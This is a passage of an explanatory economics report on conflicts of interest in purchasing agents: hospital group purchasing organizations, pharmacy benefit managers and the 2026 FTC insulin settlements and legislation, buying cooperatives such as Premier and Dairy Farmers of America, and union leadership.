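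HFMA's *Senate committee examines ways to strengthen the supply chain for hospital drugs* (2025), a report by an association of hospital finance managers, counts 323 drugs in shortage in early 2024 and 199 in September 2025. At the Senate hearing it covers, Andrew Rechenberg, an economist with a group that promotes American manufacturing, blamed GPO contracts for the shortages. He testified that only subsidized imports can meet the "rock-bottom prices" GPOs demand, so American producers close and hospitals come to depend on a single foreign source. During a shortage, hospitals may then pay markups of 300 to 500 percent.

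Colvill (2026) told the Senate in *Testimony of Stephen Colvill, MBA* that injectable drugs in shortage cost $9 on average in 2024, compared with $118 for those not in shortage. This fits the argument that manufacturers earn too little on cheap drugs to invest in reliable production. It does not prove that low prices cause shortages, because cheap drugs may differ in other ways, such as the age of the factories that make them.

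Colvill, a drug supply researcher at Duke University who once worked for a maker of generic injectables, traces the problem to how hospitals are paid. Medicare and many private insurers pay a hospital the same amount whichever manufacturer it chooses, so the hospital gains from a lower price but gets nothing extra for choosing a reliable supplier. Shortages also cost each hospital fairly little. Marta Wosińska of the Brookings Institution estimated the cost at about $60,000 a year, and Colvill cites an estimate of $150,000 for additional labor. Yet one shortage of norepinephrine, a drug for septic shock, may have cost society over $13 billion through hundreds of deaths.

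On this account, the GPOs are not captured, because they get their members the low prices the members want. Patients, who are not members, bear most of the risk.

Both complaints about GPOs can be true because they mostly concern different products. A dominant device maker can protect its other sales by offering rebates on products that hospitals cannot get elsewhere. When several firms make the same vial, hospitals can easily compare prices, so competition between GPOs can push the price down despite the fee. A 3 percent fee gives a GPO little reason to care about reliability, because the GPO loses only 27 cents when a $9 vial does not arrive.

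The complaints that hospitals pay too much and that manufacturers receive too little are harder to reconcile when critics make them about the same drug. Both could still be true, because the manufacturer pays the fee out of the sale price. A 3 percent fee on a $9 vial leaves the manufacturer $8.73. The 11.12 percent fee that GAO found one generic drug supplier paying would leave it $8.00.

The proposed remedies conflict. Colvill wants Medicare to pay hospitals a bonus for buying from reliable manufacturers under committed contracts, building on a draft bill that the Senate Finance Committee released in 2024. A 20 percent bonus would cost up to $3 billion a year. At the 2025 hearing, Tony Paquin, who runs a medical supply company, proposed protecting GPOs' fees only if hospitals may buy American-made drugs outside their contracts without penalty. That would help domestic firms that GPO contracts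 now exclude, but it would also weaken the promise of steady orders, which Colvill argues gives manufacturers a reason to invest in better factories.

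## What happened when clients of drug-benefit managers asked for the rebates?

Three pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs), CVS Caremark, Express Scripts and Optum Rx, process roughly 80 percent of America's 6.6 billion prescriptions a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Express Scripts Order Completes Drug Benefit Manager Overhaul*. A PBM's clients are the insurers and employers that hire it to bargain for them. The patients in the clients' health plans, whom the industry calls "members", depend on the PBM's choices but do not hire it.

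PBMs used to keep part of the rebates that drugmakers paid. As clients demanded all of the rebates, the three largest PBMs set up subsidiaries that collect fees from drugmakers. A PBM's promise to hand over every rebate does not require it to hand over those fees.

### Where a PBM's money comes from

A PBM draws up the formulary, the list of drugs that a health plan covers and the terms on which it covers them. A drugmaker with close rivals will pay for a good place on that list, usually through a rebate on each prescription. Besides what clients pay it directly, a PBM can earn money in four ways:

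- It keeps a share of the rebates.
- It charges drugmakers fees for administration or data, often as a percentage of the list price.
- It charges an employer more for a drug than it pays the pharmacy. If the employer pays $20 for a generic and the pharmacy gets $12, the PBM keeps $8. The industry calls this spread pricing.
- It sends patients to pharmacies that its parent company owns, which earn a margin on each drug.

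### Why a higher list price can pay better

Suppose two similar insulins compete for a place on a formulary. Insulin A has a list price of $300 a month and a $200 rebate, while insulin B has a list price of $100 and a $10 rebate. The PBM keeps 10 percent of the rebate and collects a fee of 3 percent of the list price. (These are round numbers, for illustration, and they leave out what the wholesaler and the pharmacy earn.)

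| Per month | Insulin A | Insulin B |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $300 | $100 |
| Price after the rebate | $100 | $90 |
| Rebate that reaches the employer | $180 | $9 |
| Rebate that the PBM keeps | $20 | $1 |
| Fee to the PBM | $9 | $3 |
| PBM's total income | $29 | $4 |
| Cost to employer and patient together | $120 | $91 |
| Drugmaker's income | $91 | $87 |

Insulin B has the lower net price, but the PBM earns more from A. The employer and the patient together pay $29 more for A, of which the PBM gets $25 and the drugmaker $4.

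Suppose a drug has a list price *L* and a rebate *r*, and the PBM keeps a share *k* of the rebate and collects a fee at rate *t* on the list price. The PBM earns *k* × *r* + *t* × *L*, and the employer and patient pay *L* − (1 − *k*) × *r*. If the list price and the rebate rise by the same amount, the price after the rebate stays the same, but both parts of the PBM's income increase.

The health plan determines how the employer and the patient divide the extra $29. Many plans have a deductible, an amount that patients must spend each year before the insurance pays. Once patients have met it, some plans charge them a percentage of the list price and others a flat sum.

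| What the plan charges the patient | Patient's cost, A | Patient's cost, B | Employer's cost, A | Employer's cost, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full list price (deductible not yet met) | $300 | $100 | −$180 | −$9 |
| 20 percent of the list price | $60 | $20 | $60 | $71 |
| A flat $30 | $30 | $30 | $90 | $61 |

In the first case, the employer pays nothing for the insulin and still collects the rebate. In the second, A costs the patient $40 more but saves the employer $11. An employer can therefore be happy with a PBM that prefers A. If it uses the rebates to lower everyone's premiums, people who need insulin subsidize their healthier colleagues. Only an employer that charges patients a flat sum pays the full $29 difference.

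Clients can strengthen the preference for A by asking for a rebate guarantee, as many do when choosing a PBM. The PBM then promises them a set amount in rebates from drugmakers. If it has guaranteed $150 a prescription, covering B would leave it $140 short on each one. The guarantee protects the client from a PBM that hides rebates, but it also rewards the PBM for choosing drugs with large rebates.

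### Three new purchasing companies

Suppose the employer insists on receiving the whole rebate. The PBM would lose $20 a month on insulin A. It can recover the money if the drugmaker cuts the rebate to $180 and pays the other $20 as a "data fee" to a company with the same owner as the PBM. The employer then receives 100 percent of the rebate, but that is still $180, the same amount as before, and the PBM and its sister company still collect $29.

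The PBM can truthfully report that its pass-through of rebates rose from 90 to 100 percent. But under both contracts the drugmaker pays $209, including fees, and the employer gets 86 percent of it. To tell whether the new contract helped, the employer would need to know every payment, including those to companies it has no contract with.

Each of the three largest PBMs gained a sister company that could collect such payments. Cigna, which owns Express Scripts, set up Ascent in 2019. CVS set up Zinc in 2020, and UnitedHealth, which owns Optum Rx, set up Emisar in 2021. *Industrial Evolution*, a policy brief on these companies, describes how they took over negotiating billions of dollars in rebates. The PBMs call them group purchasing organizations, while FTC staff call them "rebate aggregators".

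Hunterbrook's *Bullshit* located Zinc in Minnesota, Emisar in Dublin and Ascent in the Swiss town of Schaffhausen. The investigation, based on contracts, court records and interviews with former employees, concluded that the PBMs created the three companies to keep more money while technically honoring their promises to pass on all rebates. It also found that the companies had very few staff for the revenue they handled. Hunterbrook has an affiliated investment firm, so it may have a financial interest in its findings.

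The FTC's staff reached a similar but more cautious view in the FTC's *Pharmacy Benefit Managers* (2024), an interim report on the industry. As the law firm Covington (2024) summarizes it, the report suggests that the PBMs formed these companies to keep revenue from fees that do not reach clients, and to avoid regulation. The staff cited an outside estimate that fees from drugmakers doubled from $3.8 billion in 2018 to $7.6 billion in 2022, a passage quoted in Bio.News' *FTC releases interim report criticizing PBMs*. (Bio.News belongs to a drug industry group, and drugmakers blame PBMs for high prices.)

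The doubling fits the relabelling account but does not prove it. Drug spending also grew in those years, and the estimate does not show how much of the fee income would otherwise have reached clients as rebates. The companies may also do some of what a hospital GPO does. Hunterbrook reports that two smaller PBMs, Humana Pharmacy Solutions and Prime Therapeutics, also negotiate through Ascent. They may get larger discounts by pooling their patients with those of Express Scripts than they could alone. A subsidiary can negotiate larger discounts and still keep fees that its clients would have wanted.

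### Profits at the pharmacy

A second FTC staff report, in January 2025, covered money made outside rebate contracts, on specialty generics, which are unbranded versions of drugs for serious conditions such as cancer. The FTC announced that from 2017 to 2022, the three PBMs and their affiliated pharmacies took in more than $7.3 billion above the estimated cost of acquiring these drugs. They marked up some drugs by thousands of percent. PharmaVoice, a trade outlet, reports that this excess revenue grew by 42 percent a year.

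Pharmacies have to pay for staff, storage and shipping out of the $7.3 billion, but it is still a large sum for little more than 50 medicines. An employer with a perfect rebate contract would have recovered none of it, because the money came from the employer and its patients rather than from drugmakers.

### The PBMs' defence

According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), the PBMs have argued in court that drugmakers set list prices, and that rebates make drugmakers compete and can lower what patients pay. Part of this argument has good economic support. A PBM that threatens to leave a drug off its formulary has the same kind of power that Ellison and Snyder credited for hospitals' low antibiotic prices. Che's trade-off also includes large PBMs' bargaining power as a benefit.

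These are arguments for letting PBMs threaten to exclude drugs, not for the way PBMs earn money from that threat. A PBM could use the same threat to make drugmakers compete on net price, and insulin B would then win. Drugmakers control list prices, but PBMs may still influence them. In the example, a drugmaker that cut its list price and rebate together would give the PBM a reason to drop its product.

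Critics also attacked the quality of the FTC's work. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *FTC Flunks Interim Report* quotes Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, who complained of "process irregularities" and doubted the substance of the original inquiry. The American Action Forum, a think tank, notes that the Commission voted 4 to 1 to release the 2024 report. One of the four was Andrew Ferguson, who later settled with the PBMs as chairman.

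### The insulin case

In September 2024 the FTC sued the three PBMs and their purchasing companies over insulin. It explained its allegations against Express Scripts in an analysis that the Federal Register (2026) published for public comment. Some drugmakers sold the same insulin in two versions, one with a high list price and a large rebate and the other with a low list price and a small rebate. Express Scripts allegedly put the high-priced version on its standard formularies and left out the other, even when their net prices were comparable. It also allegedly kept part of the rebates, used the rest to attract clients, and withheld the drug-by-drug prices that would have let clients see what patients were paying for.

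Express Scripts agreed to settle in February 2026 without admitting these claims. Its main obligations appear in the FTC's *Decision and Order*, which would last ten years:

- If a drugmaker sells two versions of a drug, Express Scripts may not favor the one with the higher list price on its standard formularies. The rule does not apply if the low-priced version has a higher net cost or is in short supply.
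- It must offer every client a standard package in which patients pay no more than the net cost of a drug.
- By January 1, 2027, drugmakers' fees connected with that package may not depend on list prices.
- By 2028 the package must let patients receive rebates at the pharmacy counter, and it may not include rebate guarantees or spread pricing.
- Ascent must move its rebate negotiations from Switzerland to the United States by July 2028, and follow the disclosure rules of the safe harbor for GPOs.

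In the example, these terms would protect patients well. Someone who has not met the deductible would pay at most $100 for insulin A instead of $300. But the first rule covers only two versions of one company's drug, so it would not help insulin B if a rival company made B.

Most of the other terms apply only to the standard package. A client can ask in writing for something else if it signs a statement saying it has read about the package's benefits. The employer that saves $11 on insulin A has a reason to ask. Cigna's own fully insured health plans cannot opt out of the limits on what patients pay, and Express Scripts must spend at least $10 million a year for five years promoting its standard packages. The FTC's complaint had proposed a stricter rule forbidding PBMs to accept any pay based on list prices, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

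The order's definition of a rebate leaves more room for relabelling rebates as fees. The definition excludes administrative, data and other service fees, and a drug's net cost under the order is its list price minus only the rebate. If $20 of insulin A's rebate became a flat data fee, the net cost would rise from $100 to $120, and a patient paying the full net cost would pay $20 more. The ban on fees tied to list prices would prevent this only if the monitor or the FTC judged that the flat fee depended indirectly on the list price.

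The disclosures required by the rule may also go to the wrong party. A GPO makes its safe-harbor disclosures to its own members, and Ascent's members include Express Scripts. Employers are one step removed, as clients of Express Scripts. However, the order separately requires an annual report to employers on the cost of each drug.

Caremark and Zinc settled on similar terms in July. The FTC estimated that the agreement "locks in place" up to $8.5 billion in savings for consumers over ten years and could add as much as $4.5 billion from rebates at the counter. The phrase "locks in place" suggests that part of the $8.5 billion comes from things Caremark already did, and CVS Health's *CVS Caremark Announces Agreement with FTC* (2026) likewise presents the deal as an extension of the company's existing approach. The FTC's estimate for Express Scripts was up to $7 billion over ten years. All these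 figures depend on how many clients take the standard package.

UnitedHealth reached a tentative settlement for Optum Rx and Emisar in June (Olsen, 2026, *UnitedHealth, FTC reach proposed settlement in insulin case*). The PBMs had also sued the FTC, and a court dismissed that suit once they were settling (Parduhn, 2026, *Court dismisses PBMs’ lawsuit against FTC following insulin settlements*). In late October, the FTC's official page on the litigation, *In the Matter of Caremark Rx, LLC*, still listed the case as pending.

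The American Action Forum objects that some of the settlements' remedies have nothing to do with insulin and that the FTC is making industry policy through a private agreement. Congressional Democrats complain that the PBMs paid no fines, gave up no past profits and admitted nothing, according to NCPA's *Democrats attack FTC settlements with PBMs* (2026). NCPA represents independent pharmacists, who have long fought the PBMs. Pennsylvania sued the three PBMs and three insulin makers in October, seeking restitution and penalties, according to NCPA's *Pennsylvania sues to hold PBMs, insulin makers accountable, after FTC settles* (2026). The FTC's account of how the rebates worked remains an allegation because its case never reached a judgment.

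### What Congress changed in 2026

Congress went further than the FTC in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026, which became law on February 3, the day before the FTC announced its first settlement. The act treats Medicare's drug benefit and employers' health plans differently.

Starting January 1, 2028, a PBM in Medicare may earn only "bona fide service fees" for its work on covered drugs. These fees must be flat amounts at fair market value and may not depend on a drug's price, its rebate or its place on the formulary. Drugmakers may still pay rebates as a percentage of the price, but the PBM must pass them on in full to the insurer that runs the drug plan. If the PBM in the example received a flat $10 for handling either insulin, it would no longer have a reason to prefer A.

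For private employers' plans, the act lets drugmakers keep paying by percentage but requires the PBM to pass the money on to the plan. This requirement covers rebates, fees, discounts and other payments related to the plan's drug use, including those that arrive through a rebate aggregator or purchasing group. PBMs must also report to plans at least every six months on drug spending and on what they received. These duties begin with the first plan year that starts at least 30 months after the act became law, which means January 2029 for plans that run by the calendar year.

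A PBM should therefore no longer be able to keep a rebate by calling it a "data fee". On insulin A, the employer would be entitled to all $209 unless the PBM could show that part of it paid for a real service. The act still allows reasonable, disclosed payments for such services, so PBMs and their clients will probably argue about what a service is worth. A drugmaker that wants a place on the formulary has little reason to object if the PBM overcharges it for data.

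| Rule | Latest start | Income it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Express Scripts order | January 2027 for fees, January 2028 for rebates | Service fees not based on list prices, and other terms that a client requests |
| Medicare provisions | January 2028 | Flat service fees at fair market value |
| Employer-plan provisions | January 2029 for calendar-year plans | Disclosed service fees, spread pricing and margins at affiliated pharmacies |

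The Medicare rule is also limited when one company owns both the PBM and the insurer, as UnitedHealth and CVS do. A rebate that the PBM passes to the insurer then stays within the company, and whether patients benefit depends on competition between insurers and on Medicare's other rules. The employer provisions do not cover every employer, because the federal law that contains the pass-through duty generally exempts government and church plans.

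Each rule covers more kinds of payment than the promise that clients first obtained. That promise covered only rebates, so a drugmaker and a PBM could get around it by calling a payment something else. The employer provisions cover payments from drugmakers under almost any name. But a PBM that loses $29 a month on insulin A can try to recover it by charging the same employer $29 more for a generic from its own pharmacy. The act would require the PBM to report the spending, but not to return the money.

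## Do cooperatives stay loyal because their members own them?

The new rules for pharmacy benefit managers are meant to cover every payment that an agent might keep. A cooperative needs such rules less, because its members own it and any money it keeps is theirs. Ownership removes much of the conflict over supplier fees, but only while members control the money and want similar things. Hospitals that owned one of the largest GPOs eventually sold it, and dairy farmers have sued a farmer-owned cooperative.

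### How a patronage refund works

The members of a buying cooperative own its shares and usually run it indirectly. Mikami (2016) describes the typical arrangement: a general assembly of members chooses the board, and the board chooses the manager. An ordinary company is run in much the same way, but it pays shareholders in proportion to the shares they hold. A cooperative usually pays members a patronage refund in proportion to how much they bought. If the surplus is *S* and total purchases are *Q*, a member that bought *q* receives *S* × *q*/*Q*.

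Suppose a cooperative's hospitals buy $20 million of supplies a year. Suppliers pay the cooperative 3 percent of that, or $600,000, and it spends $180,000 on staff and offices. It returns the remaining $420,000 to the hospitals in proportion to their purchases, so a hospital gets back $420 on $20,000 of syringes.

If suppliers raise their prices by 10 percent, a GPO that keeps its fees earns another $60,000. The cooperative collects the same $60,000 for its members, but they pay suppliers $2 million more, so they are $1.94 million worse off. They have a strong reason to replace a manager who accepts the increase. They also don't need to worry if a supplier wins a contract by paying a high fee, because the fee comes back to them and works like a discount.

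This works only if refunds are proportional to purchases. Suppose a higher fee adds $1 million to what members pay, and one hospital makes 5 percent of the purchases but holds 15 percent of the shares. The hospital pays $50,000 of the increase. A patronage refund would return that $50,000, but a dividend on its shares would return $150,000, with the extra $100,000 coming from the other members. A customer with no shares would get nothing back unless its contract entitled it to part of the fee.

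### When members make good owners

Hansmann's *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006) is the best-known account of when customers or suppliers should own a firm. Hansmann defines owners as the people who have the right both to control a firm and to receive its profits. Owners nearly always also deal with the firm in some other way. Investors, for example, supply its capital, so Hansmann calls an investor-owned company a kind of "capital cooperative".

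Each group that could own the firm brings two kinds of cost. The owners must supervise managers and agree on decisions, and everyone else must deal with a firm that may take advantage of them. Hansmann's rule is to choose the group *j* with the lowest total

*C*<sup>o</sup><sub>j</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> *C*<sup>c</sup><sub>ij</sub>

Here *C*<sup>o</sup><sub>j</sub> is the cost of ownership by group *j*, and *C*<sup>c</sup><sub>ij</sub> is the cost to group *i* of dealing with a firm that *j* owns. These invented figures for a hospital buying group show how the answer can change:

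| Owners | Cost of ownership | Cost to hospitals of dealing with the firm | Cost to investors of dealing with the firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | $1 million | $5 million | $0 | $6 million |
| Hospitals with similar needs | $2 million | $0 | $1 million | $3 million |
| Hospitals with very different needs | $6 million | $0 | $1 million | $7 million |

Customers or suppliers gain most from owning a firm when it could otherwise exploit them. Many small farmers faced a few large buyers of their crops, so they formed marketing cooperatives. In the early twentieth century, farmers also set up cooperatives to make fertilizer, because they couldn't judge its contents and commercial producers took advantage of that.

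Hansmann argues that the main drawback of ownership is that owners must make decisions together. They spend time on meetings and alliances, and the decisions may favor the best-informed members or whoever controls the agenda. Successful cooperatives therefore tend to have members with nearly identical interests. Farm cooperatives typically handle a single crop, even though selling several would spread their risk. Hansmann thinks owners' ability to monitor managers matters less. Employees know their firm well and should be good at this, yet they rarely own large firms.

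The economists Willoughby and Fignole object that there is little direct evidence for this explanation and that it ignores how groups of owners can adapt, according to SciPod's *Challenging Traditional Economic Assumptions About Capitalism, Socialism and Enterprise Ownership*. Hansmann infers the costs mostly from which kinds of firm survive, and a firm may survive for other reasons. But Abrardi, Colombo and Mori note that customers usually differ from each other more than investors do, which makes joint decisions more costly, and that customers' ownership rights are hard to transfer. A member of a cooperative often can't sell its stake for what the business is worth, so it has a reason to favor a stock market listing.

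### Premier's hospitals sell

Premier was once owned by 200 nonprofit health care organizations, according to a profile by NIST, the federal standards agency. In the prospectus for its share sale, Premier (2013) counted 181 owners among its members, which included about 2,900 hospitals. Some owners were systems with many hospitals, but Premier also served members that owned no part of it.

Premier completed the listing on October 1, 2013, at $27 a share. It raised $821.7 million and paid $543.9 million of that to the member owners for part of their stakes (Premier 2013). The owners kept about 78 percent of the company, worth roughly $3 billion at the offer price. They could exchange one-seventh of their initial units each year for ordinary shares or cash.

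In return, the owners let Premier keep much more of its annual earnings. The month before the listing, they had received a distribution of $214.5 million covering half a year. Under the new contracts, each owner would get 30 percent of the fees that suppliers paid on its purchases. Premier's estimates imply that these payments would have totaled about $105 million for all of the previous financial year. The owners would also receive enough to cover their taxes on the partnership's income.

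The hospitals agreed to this exchange and received a good price, so it was not in itself capture. But it weakened the link between an owner's return and its purchases. A patronage refund rises with what a hospital buys, while the value of a share depends on Premier's total profit, including what it earns from other hospitals. A hospital that sold its shares no longer gained from that profit, but it also gave up votes.

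In August 2020, Premier converted the remaining member units into ordinary shares. It also agreed to pay the member owners about $474 million to end a contract that entitled them to most of certain tax savings, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Premier, Inc. eliminates dual-class structure to simplify ownership* (2020). Investors sued, alleging that the payout to the member hospitals was grossly unfair to the company. Their law firm, Robbins Geller, reported a $71 million settlement, which a Delaware court approved in June 2024. Once outside investors own part of an agent, its board has to choose between two groups of owners, and either may sue.

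Meanwhile, hospitals got a larger share of the fees as their ownership shrank:

| Period | Owners | Members' share of supplier fees |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2013 | Member hospitals and health systems | No standard share; owners received distributions of profit |
| From October 2013 | Members (about 78 percent) and public investors | 30 percent for member owners |
| Year to June 2020 | Members and public investors | Mid-30s percent, across all members |
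| After August 2020 | Holders of ordinary shares, including former member owners | High 40s to low 50s percent, as forecast in 2020 |
| Year to June 2026 | Public investors, then a private equity firm | Mid-60s percent, as forecast in 2025 |

On a $600 fee for syringes, the hospital's share would have risen from $180 to about $390, probably because its contracts came up for renewal and other GPOs wanted its business. Premier listed competitive pressure to raise members' share of fees among its risks. On an August 2025 earnings call, it said the share would settle in the high 60s percent once it had renewed all the contracts from the 2020 restructuring. The 2020 contracts also generally removed a clause that had let members leave at will, so members gave up some freedom in return.

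Hospitals did not necessarily do better without ownership. The 30 percent came on top of shares worth billions, and a hospital's share of the fee doesn't measure the prices Premier negotiated. Premier's own fee income hardly fell in its last year as a public company. In the quarter to September 2025 it was $132.4 million, down from $132.6 million a year earlier, because members were buying more through its contracts (Premier (2025)).

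Patient Square Capital, a private equity firm that invests in health care, completed its purchase of Premier on November 25, 2025. Premier (2025) valued the deal at $2.6 billion, or $28.25 a share, only $1.25 above the 2013 offer price, not counting dividends. The trade outlet Healthcare Dive reported that the board resigned, leaving the chief executive and the finance chief as directors. Hospitals that once elected the whole board now depend on their contracts and their ability to take their business elsewhere.

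### Farmers sue a farmers' cooperative

Dairy Farmers of America (DFA) sells its members' milk, so the members want DFA to get a high price for it. On Hansmann's account, they should be good owners because they make much the same product and know the business.

In October 2009, two farm families from Vermont and New York sued Dairy Farmers of America (DFA) and two large milk processors, Dean Foods and HP Hood. They alleged that the three worked together to hold down farmers' pay and deny them access to processing plants, according to Agri-Pulse's *DFA, Northeast farmers settle antitrust suit for $50 million* (2014). They also claimed that farmers had to join DFA or its marketing arm to survive, according to Just Food's *Dairy Farmers of America settles pricing suit*.

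A cooperative's managers could gain from a deal that lowers its members' earnings. Suppose a cooperative sells 10 million hundredweight (hundred-pound units) of milk a year at $18 each and keeps 20 cents of each sale, which gives it a budget of $2 million. A processor then offers to take milk only through the cooperative, at $17. Independent farmers have to join to sell to the plant, and the cooperative's sales rise to 12 million hundredweight. Its budget grows to $2.4 million, while its original members lose $10 million a year. These figures are invented, and no court found that DFA had made such a bargain.

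DFA denied the claims, calling them "without merit," and said it was settling because its defense had become too expensive. Dean had already agreed to pay $30 million in 2011. Judge Christina Reiss rejected DFA's first offer of $50 million after some farmers objected that it would not change how the defendants did business and gave the lawyers too much, according to *Dairy Farmers of America to pay $50 million settling price fixing lawsuit*. The court approved a revised deal for the same amount in June 2016. According to the University of Maryland, the deal also included safeguards for the region's dairy farmers. An appeals court upheld the approval in 2017, according to *Allen et al v. Dairy Farmers of America*, a summary by the law firm Cohen Milstein.

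About 8,860 farms were due to receive an average of $4,000 each from the Northeast settlement, according to Dairy Herd Management's *Judge Approves $50M Settlement to Northeast Dairy Farmers*. DFA admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement did not decide whether the claims were true. In a similar case in the Southeast, DFA and other defendants agreed in January 2013 to pay $158.6 million (Dairy Foods' *Dairy Farmers of America settle with producers in Southeast Milk Antitrust suit* (2013)).

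Damages are also a poor way to discipline a cooperative. When DFA pays them, the money comes from a business its farmers own, so members who receive checks have helped fund them, while the managers may lose nothing. Changing how the cooperative works could help members more, which may be why some farmers opposed the first offer.

DFA itself later became a much larger buyer of milk. Dean filed for bankruptcy in November 2019, and the following March DFA bid $433 million for 44 of Dean's plants. No other bid came close, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2020). A plant earns more when milk is cheap. That need not hurt DFA's members if the plants' profits come back to them in proportion to the milk they supply. But it makes the milk price a worse measure of how well DFA serves them, so they have to watch the plants' accounts too.

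### Why hardware stores kept their cooperative

Ace Hardware supplies thousands of independent hardware stores, which own it together. Hansmann writes that seven systems like it, including True Value, once handled most of America's consumer hardware.

The stores make good owners for three reasons. They sell similar goods and deal with Ace constantly, so they quickly notice bad prices or late deliveries. Each store also invests in the brand and can't easily switch, so it has a strong reason to want control. And Ace seldom has to punish its owners. Hansmann contrasts hardware with fast food, where one dirty restaurant damages the whole chain and the head office must be ready to expel the restaurant's operator. Fast-food chains usually belong to investors, probably because co-owners expect equal treatment and find it hard to discipline one another.

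The person who casts a store's vote in a cooperative has usually put money into the store, so an independent shopkeeper who tolerates a wasteful head office personally pays for the waste. But the hospital executive who deals with a GPO spends the hospital's money.

None of this guarantees that a cooperative will last. True Value had the same kind of members, yet they sold a controlling stake to a private equity firm in 2018. Similar members make a cooperative easier to run, but they may also agree more easily to sell it.

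### How an owned agent can still drift

Managers can spend the surplus before it reaches the members. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found that three large GPOs had collected $513 million in fees. They spent $238 million on operating costs and kept another $58 million, which left $217 million, or 42 cents of each dollar, for members. Some of the $58 million may have paid for services that members wanted, but members can judge that only if they see the budget and can change it.

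A listing can also reward managers in ways that a cooperative can't. When Premier set its share price, it gave employees options on about 2.1 million shares, along with other stock awards. Premier also kept $277.8 million of the proceeds, partly for possible acquisitions. The executives therefore stood to gain from a plan that needed the owners' approval, though this doesn't prove that the plan was bad for the owners.

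Large members have more power than small ones because the others need them. Suppose a cooperative has fixed costs of $10 million a year and one member makes 15 percent of its purchases. If that member leaves, the rest must cover another $1.5 million a year, so they are better off granting any concession that costs less than that to keep it. A member with 0.1 percent of purchases could ask for only $10,000. Better terms for a large member can therefore help small ones, as long as the terms cost them less than its departure would. Any further concessions reflect only the large member's influence and don't benefit the small members.

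Just before Premier's listing, one New York purchasing group held about 15 percent of the partnership, though it had become an owner only that January. The two largest regional groups, which brought in about 17 percent of Premier's fees, signed seven-year contracts instead of the standard five. They also had to hand over the fees from their own supplier contracts and would get 30 percent back. It isn't clear whether this was better or worse than the standard deal. The voting rules favored large owners more clearly. A trustee cast all of the member owners' votes as a block, following the majority on most matters and backing the leading candidates in board elections. The members held 78 percent of the company's votes, so owners with just over half of the members' votes could direct the whole block.

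Officials of a member organization can also benefit personally at their employer's expense. According to Robbins Geller, the holders of Premier's special shares included health care companies affiliated with its directors. Premier also gave its outside directors stock units worth about $300,000 in total at the time of the listing. This is ordinary pay for directors, but a hospital executive on such a board receives the stock personally, while the hospital bears the cost if the GPO bargains badly. A farmer or shopkeeper on a cooperative's board may also benefit from the position, but personally loses money if the cooperative bargains badly.

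Finally, an agent can use ownership to stop members from leaving. HHS OIG's *OIG Advisory Opinion No. 13-09* (2013) describes an unnamed GPO that proposed to offer members shares in its parent. In exchange, they would extend their contracts for five to seven years, promise not to buy less and give up part of their fees. Premier's owners faced a similar restraint, because if they stopped using its GPO, Premier could buy back the units they were not yet allowed to exchange. Such members gain a vote but lose much of their ability to threaten to leave.

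### How often cooperatives become investor-owned

Hansmann's examples show that conversion is not rare, but they don't show how often it happens. Stock exchanges used to belong to the brokers who traded on them, and many became investor-owned once new technology exposed them to competition. MasterCard, which belonged to its member banks, sold shares to the public in 2006 under threat of antitrust action. Investor-owned firms took back the fertilizer business after federal disclosure rules helped buyers judge quality. Conversion can also go the other way. Bank of America sold Visa to the banks that issued Visa cards because those banks feared Bank of America would exploit them.

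In the exchange and fertilizer examples, customers gave up ownership when competition or better information protected them instead. Premier's hospitals may have reasoned the same way, since they could bargain for a larger share of the fees by threatening to join another GPO. But hospitals can compare the shares of fees that GPOs offer much more easily than the prices GPOs obtain, so they may have given up their votes while they still had no good way to check how well Premier bargained.

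## When have union negotiators served employers or themselves?

Premier's hospitals gave up their votes but could still move to another GPO, and workers in a union seldom have a similar option. Under American law, a majority of the employees in a workplace can choose a union, which then bargains for all of them, including those who voted against it. In about half the states, a private-sector worker can refuse to pay the union anything, but its contract still sets that worker's wages. Employees can vote a union out, though generally not during the first three years of a contract. Otherwise a worker can escape a bad contract only by changing jobs, so workers have to rely mainly on voting and speaking up within the union to hold it accountable.

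A union sells its members' labor, while a GPO buys supplies. Many unions charge dues as a percentage of pay, so a raise increases the union's income too. This gives the union a reason to seek higher pay for its members, whereas a GPO's percentage fee rewards it when its members pay higher prices. But the union's incentive is weak. As an illustration, suppose 10,000 workers who earn $60,000 a year strike for six weeks and win a $5,000 raise. Each loses about $6,900 in wages and recovers it from the raise in under a year and a half. The union pays each striker $500 a week, or $30 million in all. If dues are 1.5 percent of pay, the raise brings in an extra $750,000 a year, so the union needs 40 years to recover the strike pay. Officers who think mainly about the treasury will settle too early unless members can replace them.

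### Why union leaders are hard to replace

The sociologist Robert Michels doubted that members could do this. In *Political Parties* (1911), Michels studied Europe's socialist parties and unions, especially in Germany. They were committed to equality, so they should have been the least likely organizations to fall under the rule of a few. Michels argued that they did so anyway:

1. Thousands of members can't settle every question in a meeting, so they hand the work to full-time officials.
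2. The officials learn the business, run the staff and the newspaper, and become practiced speakers. Most members stay away from meetings.
3. The officials earn more money and respect than they did at their old jobs, and losing an election would send them back. They use their advantages to stay in office, and they avoid fights that could destroy the organization and their jobs with it.

The United Auto Workers (UAW) long fitted what Michels called the iron law of oligarchy, the tendency of organizations to come under the control of a few leaders. One group, the Administration Caucus, ran the union for nearly 80 years (Truthout, *Reform Candidate Wins United Auto Workers Presidency in Stunning Upset*). In 2020 the union's president acknowledged that the executive board had long opposed letting members elect top officers directly (Szczesny 2020, *UAW Reforms May Face Top-Level Resistance*).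 The board's supporters argued that direct elections would let outsiders influence the union.

A single democratic union is enough to show that the law isn't iron. Lipset, Trow and Coleman (1956) described one in *Union Democracy*, a study of the International Typographical Union, which represented American printers. It had two lasting parties that competed for office, and sitting presidents sometimes lost. Lipset and colleagues credited several conditions:

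- Printers were skilled and fairly well paid, so a defeated officer could return to the trade without a great loss of income or standing.
- They often worked at night and spent their free time together, in clubs and sports leagues that the union's leaders did not control. Opponents of the leadership could meet and organize there.
- The local unions were older than the national one and kept much of their independence, which gave opponents a base.
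- Members had similar enough interests that losing an election was tolerable.

Lipset and colleagues doubted that many other unions could copy the printers, because few had the same conditions. A car worker who becomes a national officer leaves an assembly line for an office and a much larger salary, and so has more to lose from defeat than a printer would. But an outside authority can provide some of what the printers had, such as fair elections and protection for the leadership's opponents, and American law tries to do this.

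### Three American rules

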